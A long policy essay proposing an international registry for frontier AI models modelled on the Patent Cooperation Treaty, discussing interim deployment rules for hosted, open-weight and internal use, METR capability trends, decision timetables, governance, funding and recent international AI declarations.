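Auditors may confirm that Larkfield's dossier is honest, but A, B and C still have to decide what to do about the model. The PCT deliberately postpones national decisions, and inventors gain a great deal from the delay. In an AI registry, the effect of the delay would depend on what the developer could do with its model in the meantime. The PCT has no rule about what applicants may do with their inventions while they wait, because patent law doesn't need one.

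### Articles 22 to 24

In WIPO's treaty text, Article 22 sets the month-30 deadline but lets states allow more time, and the European Patent Office allows 31 months. Article 23 bars offices from processing an application before the deadline unless the applicant expressly asks. Under Article 24, an applicant who misses a state's deadline loses the application there, unless the office chooses to maintain it.

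Article 23 protects the applicant. Without it, an office could demand a translation in month 14 or refuse the patent before the applicant had studied the search report. Article 28 extends this protection into the national phase by giving the applicant a period to amend the application. The office may not grant or refuse a patent before that period ends unless the applicant agrees.

The Swedish heart-valve firm benefits because the expensive part comes last. According to WIPO's guide for applicants, the national phase brings the largest costs before a patent is granted, including translations, office fees and local patent agents. Compared with filing separate applications, the firm has up to 18 more months to find out whether hospitals want the valve. If they don't, it can abandon the application without paying those costs. Life Sciences IP Review's *Divergent patent pathways* reports that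 many small biotechnology companies with little money use the treaty for this reason, although the patents they eventually pursue are nearly always in Europe and the United States.

The delay leaves competitors uncertain. A French manufacturer can read the Swedish application from month 18, but it may not learn until month 30 whether the firm wants a patent in France, and it will wait even longer to learn what the patent covers. *Patent Application Outcomes across the Trilateral Patent Offices* (Jensen, Palangkaraya and Webster, 2005) studied applications from the early 1990s and found that the average time from filing to grant was 2.0 years in the United States, 4.5 at the European Patent Office and 6.7 in Japan. None of those applications went through the PCT, whose 30 months can add to the wait. In the meantime, the French manufacturer has to choose between risking a lawsuit and staying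 out of a market that may turn out to be open.

### A pending patent and a pending permission

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but doesn't give the owner permission to use it, so the Swedish firm can sell its valve while the application is pending. The firm needs approval from medical regulators, but they don't wait for the patent office. The treaty's drafters could therefore leave national patent decisions open for 30 months without deciding whether anyone could sell valves in the meantime.

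In the registry, each state would decide whether Larkfield may release its model there. The effect of the 30-month time limit would depend on whether the company may release the model while a state is still deciding. If it may, a government that never decides has in effect approved the model. If the company has to wait, any delay acts as a temporary ban, and never deciding amounts to refusal.

The choice also determines whether governments must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts two earlier views on this. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify intervention, which assumes that governments have to make the case. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. If release is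 allowed during the wait, the burden falls on governments, and C could hardly meet it because it has no testers. Barring release puts the burden on Larkfield, which has the model and the test results.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a version of the stricter rule, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before starting a large training run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release and a test for each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed these tests.

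The paper also recounts how American drug law came to require proof of safety. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent. It had tested the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. A short deadline favours the company if it can start selling when the regulator runs out of time.

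Barring release also has drawbacks. Most models will probably not cause a disaster, and people who could have used one to find faults in their own networks have to do without it. Under either rule, the registry would need to change parts of the PCT. Article 23 would stop B's institute from examining the model until the time limit expired or Larkfield agreed. Article 24 would work even worse if release were allowed during the wait, because Larkfield could ignore C's deadline and its filing there would lapse while the model stayed on sale. In the registry, missing a deadline should end the developer's permission to deploy and leave the filing in place.

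### Larkfield's model during the wait

Suppose first that Larkfield wants to sell **hosted access**, keeping the model on its own servers. If the interim rule allows release, Larkfield can open accounts in all three states on the first day and close those in C if C later refuses. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that a developer can take hosted models offline quickly. But closing the accounts doesn't undo harm already done, and a hospital in C that had come to rely on the model would press its government not to refuse. If the interim rule bars release, customers in each state must wait for their own government's decision.

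Remote access is a problem when states' decisions differ. If A approves the model and C hasn't decided, someone in C can connect through a server in A or buy a product that runs on the model from a company in A. Larkfield can check billing addresses and payment cards, which will stop casual users but not determined ones. A could require these checks as a condition of approval. Even perfect checks wouldn't protect C from a criminal in A who used the model to attack a hospital in C.

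**Open weights** make separate decisions nearly meaningless. If release is allowed during the wait, Larkfield can publish the weights on the first day, and a state that later refuses can't recall the copies. If each state's bar applies only within its own territory, A's approval has the same effect, because people in B and C can download the files within minutes. B and C could still punish companies that used the model openly, but they couldn't restore the filters or stop anyone from running the model in private.

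**Internal deployment** continues under either rule unless A's law covers it. Larkfield's engineers can use the model from the day it is finished, and may use it to build the next one. METR examined the extent of this practice at Anthropic in 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause.

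If METR is right, a model awaiting approval could still speed up its developer's research. A bar on release might even leave the developer more computing power for that research, since none would yet be needed to serve the new model to customers. The longer the wait, the further Larkfield's best internal model could get ahead of anything B and C had assessed. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the company, as the first of five major challenges for its scheme.

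The registry would therefore need a separate interim rule for each use:

- Larkfield could not sell hosted access until the assessors had reported. It could then do so provisionally in any state that hadn't objected, if it was able to cut off that state's customers within a day.
- It could not publish the weights anywhere until every member's time to object had expired.
- Its staff could test the model at once, but they would need A's permission to use it in their ordinary work, and A would have to tell the other members when it gave that permission.

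B and C would have to trust A to enforce the last rule. They could make compliance a condition of access to their own markets, which would matter to Larkfield but not to a developer that sells nothing abroad.

### Thirty months at the current pace

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over the PCT's 30 months, that gives

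30 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 8.3 doublings, and 2^8.3 ≈ 320

The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Multiplying that by 320 gives about 8,600 hours, or a little over four years of full-time work.

The factor of 320 is very sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a doubling time 10% longer than 3.6 months would reduce the factor to about 190, and one 10% shorter would raise it to about 610.

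The pace has also varied from year to year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. With a doubling time of 135 days, growth over 30 months would be about 110-fold. With one of seven months, the slower end of the long-run trend METR (2026) gave in January, it would be about 20-fold.

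None of these factors measures how much more useful or dangerous a model becomes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A factor of 320 therefore doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress.

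The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In its January note, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because people usually collaborate on projects that long and its tasks don't involve collaboration. Judgement also remains a weakness. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

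Naam (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. Naam also found that OpenAI's observed horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

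These objections are good reasons not to forecast what a model will do in 2029, but much weaker reasons for a 30-month wait. Even with the factor of 20 from the slower trend, governments would be deciding about a model that its developer had long since replaced.

### A timetable in days

The doubling time can also suggest a better deadline. If governments will accept the time horizon of the best models growing by a factor of *g* while they deliberate, they can wait for

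3.6 × log₂ *g* months

For growth of 50%, that is about 64 days, so the registry could aim to decide within 45 days, with one extension to 60.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| Before training | Larkfield registers the run, and the assessors agree on the core tests with the company |
| 0 | Larkfield files the full dossier and gives two institutes access to the finished model |
| 3 | The receiving office confirms that the dossier is complete and sends it to the other members |
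| 24 | The institutes report; provisional hosted access begins where no state has objected |
| 31 | Last day for governments to send follow-up questions |
| 45 | Each state allows, restricts or refuses deployment, or gives reasons for an extension |
| 60 | Final deadline |

Assessors can test a frontier model in three weeks only if they have prepared their tests during training, as *Certified Safe* recommends, and have full access from day 0. The clock should therefore stop if Larkfield withholds access or replaces the model with a different version. The members should also be able to revise the timetable if the institutes regularly need more time, as the United States did when it lengthened the 60-day limit in its drug law.

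Developers release models so quickly that even this timetable would be a noticeable delay. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A 45-day wait would take up about 60% of that interval, and the PCT's 30 months would span 12 such intervals. The wait would delay each model but wouldn't necessarily make releases less frequent, because Larkfield could train the next model while governments considered the current one. Larkfield would probably object most to the 24 days before provisional access, which is shorter than the 30 days for which developers may give the US government early access.

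The pace would strain the assessors more. If 15 developers each submitted a model every 76 days and each assessment took 21 days, about four assessments would be under way at any time (15 × 21 ÷ 76). If two institutes worked on each assessment, eight teams would have to work almost continuously. The registry could reduce the load by requiring a full assessment only when a model gained a new dangerous ability or lost a safeguard. Without such a rule, developers could overwhelm the assessors by releasing models quickly, even if none intended to.

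### When patent offices disagree about the same invention

Even with a good shared report, A, B and C may reach different decisions. Patent offices often do.

Jensen and colleagues compared 70,473 applications that had led to American patents and were also filed in Japan and at the European Patent Office, with priority dates from 1990 to 1995. By 2004, the Japanese office had rejected 14.6% and the European office 3.8%. Another 40% in Japan and 24% in Europe were still pending or had been withdrawn, so the eventual refusal rates may have been higher. The sample excludes inventions that the American office refused.

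de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster (2016), in *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder*, used a much larger sample of 408,133 inventions from 2001 to 2005. Inventors had applied for patents on each of them at two or more of the five largest offices, some through the PCT and some directly.

| Office | Patents granted | Share that another of the five offices refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 164,527 | 26.9% |
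| South Korea | 107,501 | 25.7% |
| United States | 297,072 | 25.2% |
| European Patent Office | 125,195 | 21.3% |
| Japan | 201,335 | 13.9% |

These rates are higher partly because they count a refusal by any of the other offices. They also count applicants who withdrew from the European office after a discouraging search report.

A disagreement can mean that one office has a stricter standard or that an examiner made a mistake. To separate the two, de Rassenfosse and colleagues modelled the decision on invention *i* at office *j* as a score:

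*y*\* = *c*ᵢ − *τ*ⱼ + *x*ᵢⱼ*β* + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *c*ᵢ is the size of the inventive step, which is the same at every office, and *τ*ⱼ is the minimum size the office requires. The term *x*ᵢⱼ*β* adjusts for other influences, such as whether the applicant is local, and *ε*ᵢⱼ covers differences between individual examiners. The office grants the patent if the score is above zero.

They estimated that 2% to 15% of each office's grants reflected a looser standard than another country's, with Japan the strictest and the United States and China the most lenient. Another 2% to 6% were inconsistent with the office's own standard. Such mistakes were generally more common in newer fields, such as software and biotechnology, than in mechanical engineering, which suggests that governments would make more of them when judging AI.

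The model assumes that each office's examiners are right on average by that office's standard. If an office consistently overlooked the same kind of evidence, its errors would look like a lenient policy. Similarly, in an AI registry, if A's institute always underestimated models' cyberattack skills, B might conclude that A tolerated more risk when A didn't know about it. The members could catch this by having each state publish both its estimate of the danger and the level of danger it accepts.

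### Whose approval exposes whom

Differences in patent standards are legitimate because their effects mostly stay within each country. If India requires a larger inventive step than Sweden, Indian manufacturers may copy the valve in India, while the Swedish patent still protects the firm in Sweden. Jensen and colleagues point out that these differences create uncertainty for companies planning to launch a product in several countries when only some will protect it. But they also find it unclear whose standard the world should adopt, and note that a single system would stop countries from changing their own laws when something unforeseen happened.

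The same argument supports separate decisions about many uses of AI. C might ban a chatbot that manipulates teenagers while A allows it with a warning. Neither government needs to persuade the other, because people in A would bear the consequences of A's choice, except for some that reach other countries through remote access.

The case for separate national decisions doesn't extend to a model that can help make a pathogen or attack foreign networks. Scholefield and colleagues argue for international agreements partly because AI's harms are hard to contain within one jurisdiction. Once one state allows a model's weights to be published, people everywhere can use it, whether that state was permissive or made a mistake. Suppose each government has a 4% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one approves it is about 12% with three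 governments and 71% with 30 (1 − 0.96³⁰). Their errors would be less independent if they all relied on one report.

Each state should therefore decide alone about dangers to its own users but give other states a say about dangers that cross borders. In the timetable above, B could object by day 45 to publication of the weights if it cited evidence that people elsewhere could use them to cause serious harm in B. The bar would then stay in place until the members had considered the evidence together. A hosted service would be easier to handle because A could approve it subject to safeguards that also protected people abroad, such as monitoring for attacks on foreign networks.

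Scholefield and colleagues would go further and let a network of AI safety institutes pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause would cover internal deployment, which objections to release can't prevent. But each state would no longer make the final decision for itself, as it does under the PCT. The network would also have to act on uncertain evidence. The paper quotes the British institute's view that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

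### Consent before the first shipment

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000 and in force since 2003, already lets importing states decide whether to accept a possible danger before it arrives. It covers living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Before the first shipment of an organism for release into the environment, the exporter or the exporting state must notify the importing state and supply a risk assessment. The importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. Within 270 days, it must normally approve the import, with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline.

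If the importing state misses its deadline, its silence does not count as consent. The state may require the exporter to carry out and pay for the risk assessment, and it can change its decision if new scientific evidence emerges. These rules would help C, which could take more time to decide and would not have to pay for tests it couldn't perform.

The protocol would still need faster deadlines for AI. At METR's current doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of about 5.5 in 270 days. The protocol's rule on silence would also be risky for open weights if one of 30 governments could block publication everywhere by failing to reply. The rule is more reasonable for hosted access, because C's silence would affect only C. To avoid losing access through inattention, a small state could declare in advance that it would follow B's decisions unless it announced otherwise.

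Model weights are far easier to smuggle than seed, and unapproved seed still crosses borders even though officials can inspect shipments at ports. In the late 1990s, Argentina had approved a genetically modified soybean that Brazil had not. Farmers in southern Brazil planted smuggled seed, and in 2003 the Brazilian government allowed them to sell the harvest.

The protocol also exempts organisms that stay in contained use, such as in a laboratory, from the advance consent procedure. This resembles the gap for internal deployment, except that an internally deployed AI model can help design the next one, unlike a modified plant in a sealed greenhouse. Large exporters of modified crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, have not joined. The protocol's members can still require exporters in those countries to get consent before shipping to them, because they control their own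 borders. That control doesn't extend to open weights, which can be downloaded without passing through a border check.

### Agreeing on a filing before agreeing on rules

Governments often can't agree on what the law should be. WIPO's members began negotiating common conditions of patentability in the early 2000s and suspended the talks in 2006. The PCT kept working because it had never depended on common conditions. If its founders had insisted on first agreeing on what deserves a patent, inventors might still be filing separately in every country.

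An AI registry could benefit in the same way. A, B and C disagree about chatbots and teenagers, about how much risk to accept and perhaps about whether frontier models are dangerous at all. They could still agree that Larkfield should file its computation figures and test results on a certain date. A state with no AI law could receive dossiers at once and write its law after seeing what developers report. C could watch a hosted model in A for six months before deciding. Because governments would hold the same evidence, they could also more easily compare their decisions with what happened afterwards and correct their standards.

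States that postpone the rules may never write them. Customers might also mistake a registration number for approval, especially if Larkfield advertised that it had registered its model in 30 countries. A "patent pending" label can mislead buyers in a similar way, but overestimating a valve's originality does them little harm. The registry would have to forbid developers from presenting a filing as an official finding that a model is safe.

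However, even a treaty that postponed every other question would have to settle, before the first filing, whether Larkfield may publish a model's weights while states are still deciding. States can wait to decide what they will accept from a hosted model because they can still withdraw it, but they would lose that option once the weights were published.

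## Who would join, run and pay for a registry

States need a forum to agree on a rule about publishing weights, a way to revise it and money to apply it. The PCT's members govern the treaty through an Assembly, leave the daily work to a secretariat and fund that work with applicants' fees.

### How members govern the PCT

Article 53 of the Patent Cooperation Treaty gives every member state one vote in the Assembly, which adopts the budget and instructs the International Bureau. Most decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast. The Bureau's Director General attends the meetings but cannot vote.

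This arrangement favours small states. Applicants from five countries filed 78% of the applications in 2025, but those countries have only five of the 159 votes. They can accept this partly because the Assembly can't grant or refuse a patent. Article 58 also protects them. The Assembly can amend the regulations, which contain most of the working rules, by three-quarters of the votes cast, but some rules can change only by unanimous consent, and others only if no state whose office acts as a searching authority objects.

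The Assembly has used this power to change the system considerably without a new treaty. In the early 2000s it added the written opinion to the search report and made each application count automatically in every member state. In 2007 it approved the supplementary search. Changing the treaty itself normally takes a special conference, but the members can alter its time limits by a unanimous vote. They did this to extend the limit in Article 22 to 30 months, though offices whose national law conflicted with the new limit could keep the old one.

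An AI registry would have to change its rules faster than the PCT does. The PCT Assembly only has to hold an ordinary session every two years, and at METR's current doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 100-fold in that time. The registry's members could let a technical committee revise the compute threshold and the core tests every three months. Each change would take effect unless a third of the members objected within 30 days.

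The registry's founders should not copy the veto that the Patent Cooperation Treaty gives to states with searching authorities. Few public institutes can test frontier models, and a government that has one could use such a veto to block any test its own companies disliked.

### Eight ratifications and twelve years

The Paris Union's committee recommended a study in September 1966, and governments signed the treaty in June 1970, after less than four years of drafting. Getting enough ratifications took more than seven years, so the treaty did not enter into force until January 1978. Inventors could file from June that year. If work on a registry started now and moved at the same speed, the registry would open in 2038.

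Article 63 required eight ratifications, at least four of them by states with major patent activity. A state met that condition in any of three ways:

- More than 40,000 patent applications a year arrived there.
- Its nationals or residents had filed at least 1,000 applications in one foreign country.
- Its patent office had received at least 10,000 applications from abroad.

The condition kept the system from starting with members whose inventors had little use for it. It named no country, so no single government had a veto.

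If the equivalent condition for an AI treaty required four states that were each home to a leading developer, the treaty might never enter into force without the United States and China, because few other countries would qualify. The condition could instead require four states with either a large market or a public institute that tests frontier models.

Governments could also join the PCT without accepting all of it. Article 64 lets a state opt out of the preliminary examination, publication or the International Court of Justice's power to settle disputes, and forbids reservations outside a short list. The United States stayed out of the preliminary examination until 1987. Members of an AI registry could opt out of the shared assessment or the public summary. But if even one state opted out of the rule on weights, the rule would no longer protect anyone, because a developer could publish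 weights from that state.

A state can leave the PCT with six months' notice, and applications filed before it leaves keep their effect. A state that left an AI registry would still know the contents of confidential dossiers it had seen, so its duty to protect them would have to continue.

The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the treaty from the start, although they disagreed about who should own an invention. American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something. Soviet law mainly offered an inventor's certificate, which entitled the inventor to payment but left control to the state. Article 2 of the treaty counts inventors' certificates as patents. Neither government had to change its system, and both wanted protection abroad for their own inventors.

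That shared interest is weaker in AI. A patent application becomes public anyway, so a government reveals little by joining the PCT. A safety dossier could reveal to a rival how capable a country's best unreleased model is, and a government that believes it is ahead has reason to keep that secret.

### What fifty filings would have to pay

Article 57 of the PCT calls for fees that normally cover the International Bureau's costs of running the treaty. Before discounts, the international filing fee would have brought in about 367 million Swiss francs in 2025:

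275,900 × 1,330 = 366,947,000

An AI registry would receive far fewer filings than the PCT. If 15 developers each filed three or four full dossiers a year, it would get about 50. At the PCT's fee, those filings would bring in 66,500 francs a year, less than the cost of one employee. A registry with an annual budget of 50 million francs would have to charge a million francs per filing.

A budget of 50 million francs is plausible. The 160 staff that Pour Demain recommended for the EU would cost 32 million at 200,000 each, leaving 18 million for computing power, security and travel.

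A large developer could afford the fee. If Larkfield rented 40,000 chips for 100 days at two dollars per chip-hour, its training run would cost about $192 million, and a million francs would add less than 1%. A start-up that had spent $10 million on an unusually capable model would find the same fee painful. The registry could avoid this by basing the fee on a developer's spending.

Relying on so few companies would be riskier than charging them a lot. No single applicant provides much of the PCT's income. If 15 developers funded an AI registry, each would provide nearly 7% of the budget on average, and the busiest would provide much more. If one moved its training to a country outside the registry, or its home government withdrew from the treaty, the secretariat might have to dismiss staff. Developers could threaten to leave when they wanted a lighter assessment.

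Governments could pay instead. Under Article 57 of the PCT, the Assembly divides any deficit among the members, taking into account how many applications came from each. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States and China would pay most of the registry's costs. If they stayed out, the few members with developers would have to pay nearly all of them.

Twenty-five members could split 50 million francs equally at two million each, a small sum for Germany but a large one for Sierra Leone. A scale based on national income would be fairer. Britain could probably fund the whole registry alone. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the latest budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The registry would cost about a tenth of that.

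However, a government that paid for everything would have even more influence than a developer. The PCT suspends a state's vote after two years without contributions, which would be too slow for a body with only a few months' money. The registry could limit each state's contribution to 15% of the budget, collect contributions three years in advance and keep a year's costs in reserve.

Developers could still pay for the tests on their own models. Passing those fees on to the institutes that do the testing would avoid Thomas's objection that PCT fees go to WIPO instead of examiners. Member states would pay for the secretariat and the inspectors, so that no developer financed its own investigators.

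### The September call and the Paris declaration

No government has proposed a registry like this one, but several recent texts call for parts of it. On 21 September 2026, 21 national leaders and ministers and the President of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the office of Finland's president published. The signatories came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

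They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make trusted evaluation available in every region, which would help a country like C. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution could run a registry, although the call mentions neither filings nor a shared dossier, and agreeing to explore an institution does not commit a state to creating one. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent when the call appeared (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

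The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed in Paris on 9 November, comes closer to a common form. Governments and companies agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository. Developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down during training or internal use.

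Nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, are on that list. An earlier version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed only six governments. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone then joined, and the later text added verification to the areas that need immediate results.

The declaration sets no deadline and doesn't define the format. Developers would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

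Twenty-four countries and the European Commission have signed at least one of the two texts. They include all ten members of the international testing network except South Korea and the United States. If they also ratified, they could easily meet an entry condition based on markets and testing institutes.

### Britain, Washington and Beijing

Britain wants an agreement that includes the two largest AI powers. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four guardrails would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and that the technology stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

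The second and third guardrails could lead to a common dossier and an outside assessment. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus. It also has no permanent staff, so even a successful compact would need another body to receive the filings.

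The United States and China have so far accepted nonbinding talks and statements. Both signed a statement with 84 other countries after the New Delhi summit earlier in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. In September, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed on a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for discussing incidents. Such a channel could deliver a warning faster than any registry, but the warning would reach only those two governments, which already know the most.

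China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which makes it legally more ambitious than anything signed in September or in Paris. President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhua describes the organisation's aims as beneficial, safe and fair AI for all humanity, but reports no duty to test models or share documents about them.

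The new organisation needn't compete with a registry. Kazakhstan helped to found it and also signed the September call. Ten days before the Shanghai ceremony, every UN member could discuss AI governance in Geneva, at a meeting that the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes as the first dedicated one of its kind. If the registry's form were public and free to copy, a state could use it without choosing between Shanghai and Paris.

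### An agency that controls access to chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the existing testing network. At first it would help run tests and develop common safeguards. Later it would monitor whether states followed them and try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and share AI's benefits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency supports civilian nuclear power.

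A separate agreement would stop exports of the most advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. This would give a government a much stronger reason to join than a simpler form or a safe harbour could. It would also affect developers that sell nothing abroad but need imported chips. Belfield argues that the chip supply is unusually easy to control because many of its steps depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use product covered by the main nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

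The plan depends on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips and whose government already controls their export. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need, but withholding them to force the United States to join would mean confronting their closest ally. The agreement could work for some years without China, but it would give China another reason to build its own chip supply.

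Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computation, and accepts that major algorithmic improvements would weaken the case. Anthropic's success with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP is evidence of such improvements. Losing access to chips would still hurt a developer, but the threat of losing it would be less likely to prevent a single dangerous training run.

### Certifying states instead of models

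Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify jurisdictions. It would check whether a state's laws and enforcement met minimum standards, and the state's own regulators would oversee individual companies. Members would enforce certification by refusing imports of products that contained AI from uncertified states. International aviation works similarly, with a UN agency auditing how governments oversee their airlines.

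This approach addresses the weakest part of the PCT model, which is that B and C have to trust A to control what Larkfield does inside its own offices. A certifier could check whether A has done so. The approach would also need fewer assessments, since examining thirty states once every three years would mean ten reviews a year, compared with 50 dossiers. But a certified state can still overlook a dangerous model, and B and C would learn nothing about Larkfield's model from A's certificate.

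If the United States did not join, the members would have to either block American AI, on which many of their own companies rely, or exempt it and make the certificate nearly worthless. Blocking Chinese products would do most members less harm, but it would also be less effective because people could still download Chinese open-weight models.

### A small club with a common form

A few governments could begin by agreeing on the shared core of a dossier. Each would request it from developers, under its own law or by arrangement, and share what it received with the others. *International AI Institutions* observes that small groups such as the G7 and the OECD can often move faster because their members already agree on much, but it leaves open whether an informal club is enough at the start.

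The OECD might be the quickest secretariat to set up, since it already collects the Hiroshima answers. It would need secure systems for confidential files, and the testing institutes would have to make the technical judgements. A club needs no treaty, so it could start within a year or two if its members had the legal power to share what developers sent them.

| Design | Without Washington | Without Beijing |
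|---|---|---|
| Agency tied to chip access | Could coordinate tests and inspections among members, but could not control most leading chips | Could restrict chips for some years, while China built its own supply |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Could certify members, but would struggle to shut out American AI | Could restrict Chinese services and products, but not downloaded weights |
| Small club with a common form | Could collect dossiers on models sold in its members' markets, unless American law forbade sharing | Could collect dossiers from Chinese companies that sold there |

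The club has the least power of the three and depends least on the American and Chinese governments. It would miss models that developers in those two countries used only internally. But it could show within months which documents governments use, and members could add certification later, once they knew which states enforced their own rules.

An early club could also make later expansion harder. If its members based the form on European law, China and the United States might refuse to adopt it. It would help if the members published drafts for outsiders to comment on and let new members propose changes on equal terms.

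### What smaller states gain and risk

Articles 50 and 51 of the PCT promise developing countries cheap technical information, training, loaned experts and equipment. An AI registry could offer C the same kind of help. For example, C's officials could spend six months at B's institute during an assessment to learn which parts of a report to question.

Critics of cooperation between patent offices worry that examiners trained by a large office learn its view of what deserves a patent along with its tools. A small office with a growing queue of applications then has a strong reason to accept foreign results quickly. Cambodia, Georgia, Moldova, Morocco and Tunisia have gone further, through agreements that let European Patent Office patents take effect there at the applicant's request. The critics worry most about medicines, because a patent granted too leniently for a minor change to a drug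 can keep cheaper versions off the market.

Defenders reply that PCT reports are not binding and that each state remains free to set its own conditions of patentability. When developing countries objected to a reform plan in 2009, the PCT's members agreed that further work must preserve that freedom. A small office that rejected foreign reports might also have nothing to replace them with.

Both arguments are sound, but an office without enough staff can make little use of its legal freedom. Some countries compromise by keeping medicines out of fast-track agreements or limiting the number of applications that can use them. Offices in South-East Asia and Latin America also share search results with their neighbours, which gives them an alternative to relying on the largest offices.

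Dependence on foreign AI already extends beyond poor countries. Aerdts (2026), a state secretary in the Dutch economics ministry, confirmed to parliament that users had lost access to a frontier model in June solely because of an American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. A registry would not have prevented this, because it would give member states information about a model but no right to use it. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, had already urged other countries to build their own AI without the United States and China, according to ThePrint's *In Delhi for AI Summit, Dutch PM Schoof calls for global collaboration* (2026). That would reduce the dependence, but it would cost far more than joining a registry.

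C could limit its reliance on B in cheaper ways. Any declaration that it will follow B's decisions could expire after two years, so that C's parliament would have to reconsider it. C could also set up a small testing team with five neighbours. If each of the six countries paid 500,000 francs, the team could employ about 15 people at the salaries assumed above. The team couldn't repeat a full assessment, but it could regrade a sample of B's tests, run others in local languages, and investigate dangers B ignored, such as the manipulation of teenagers.
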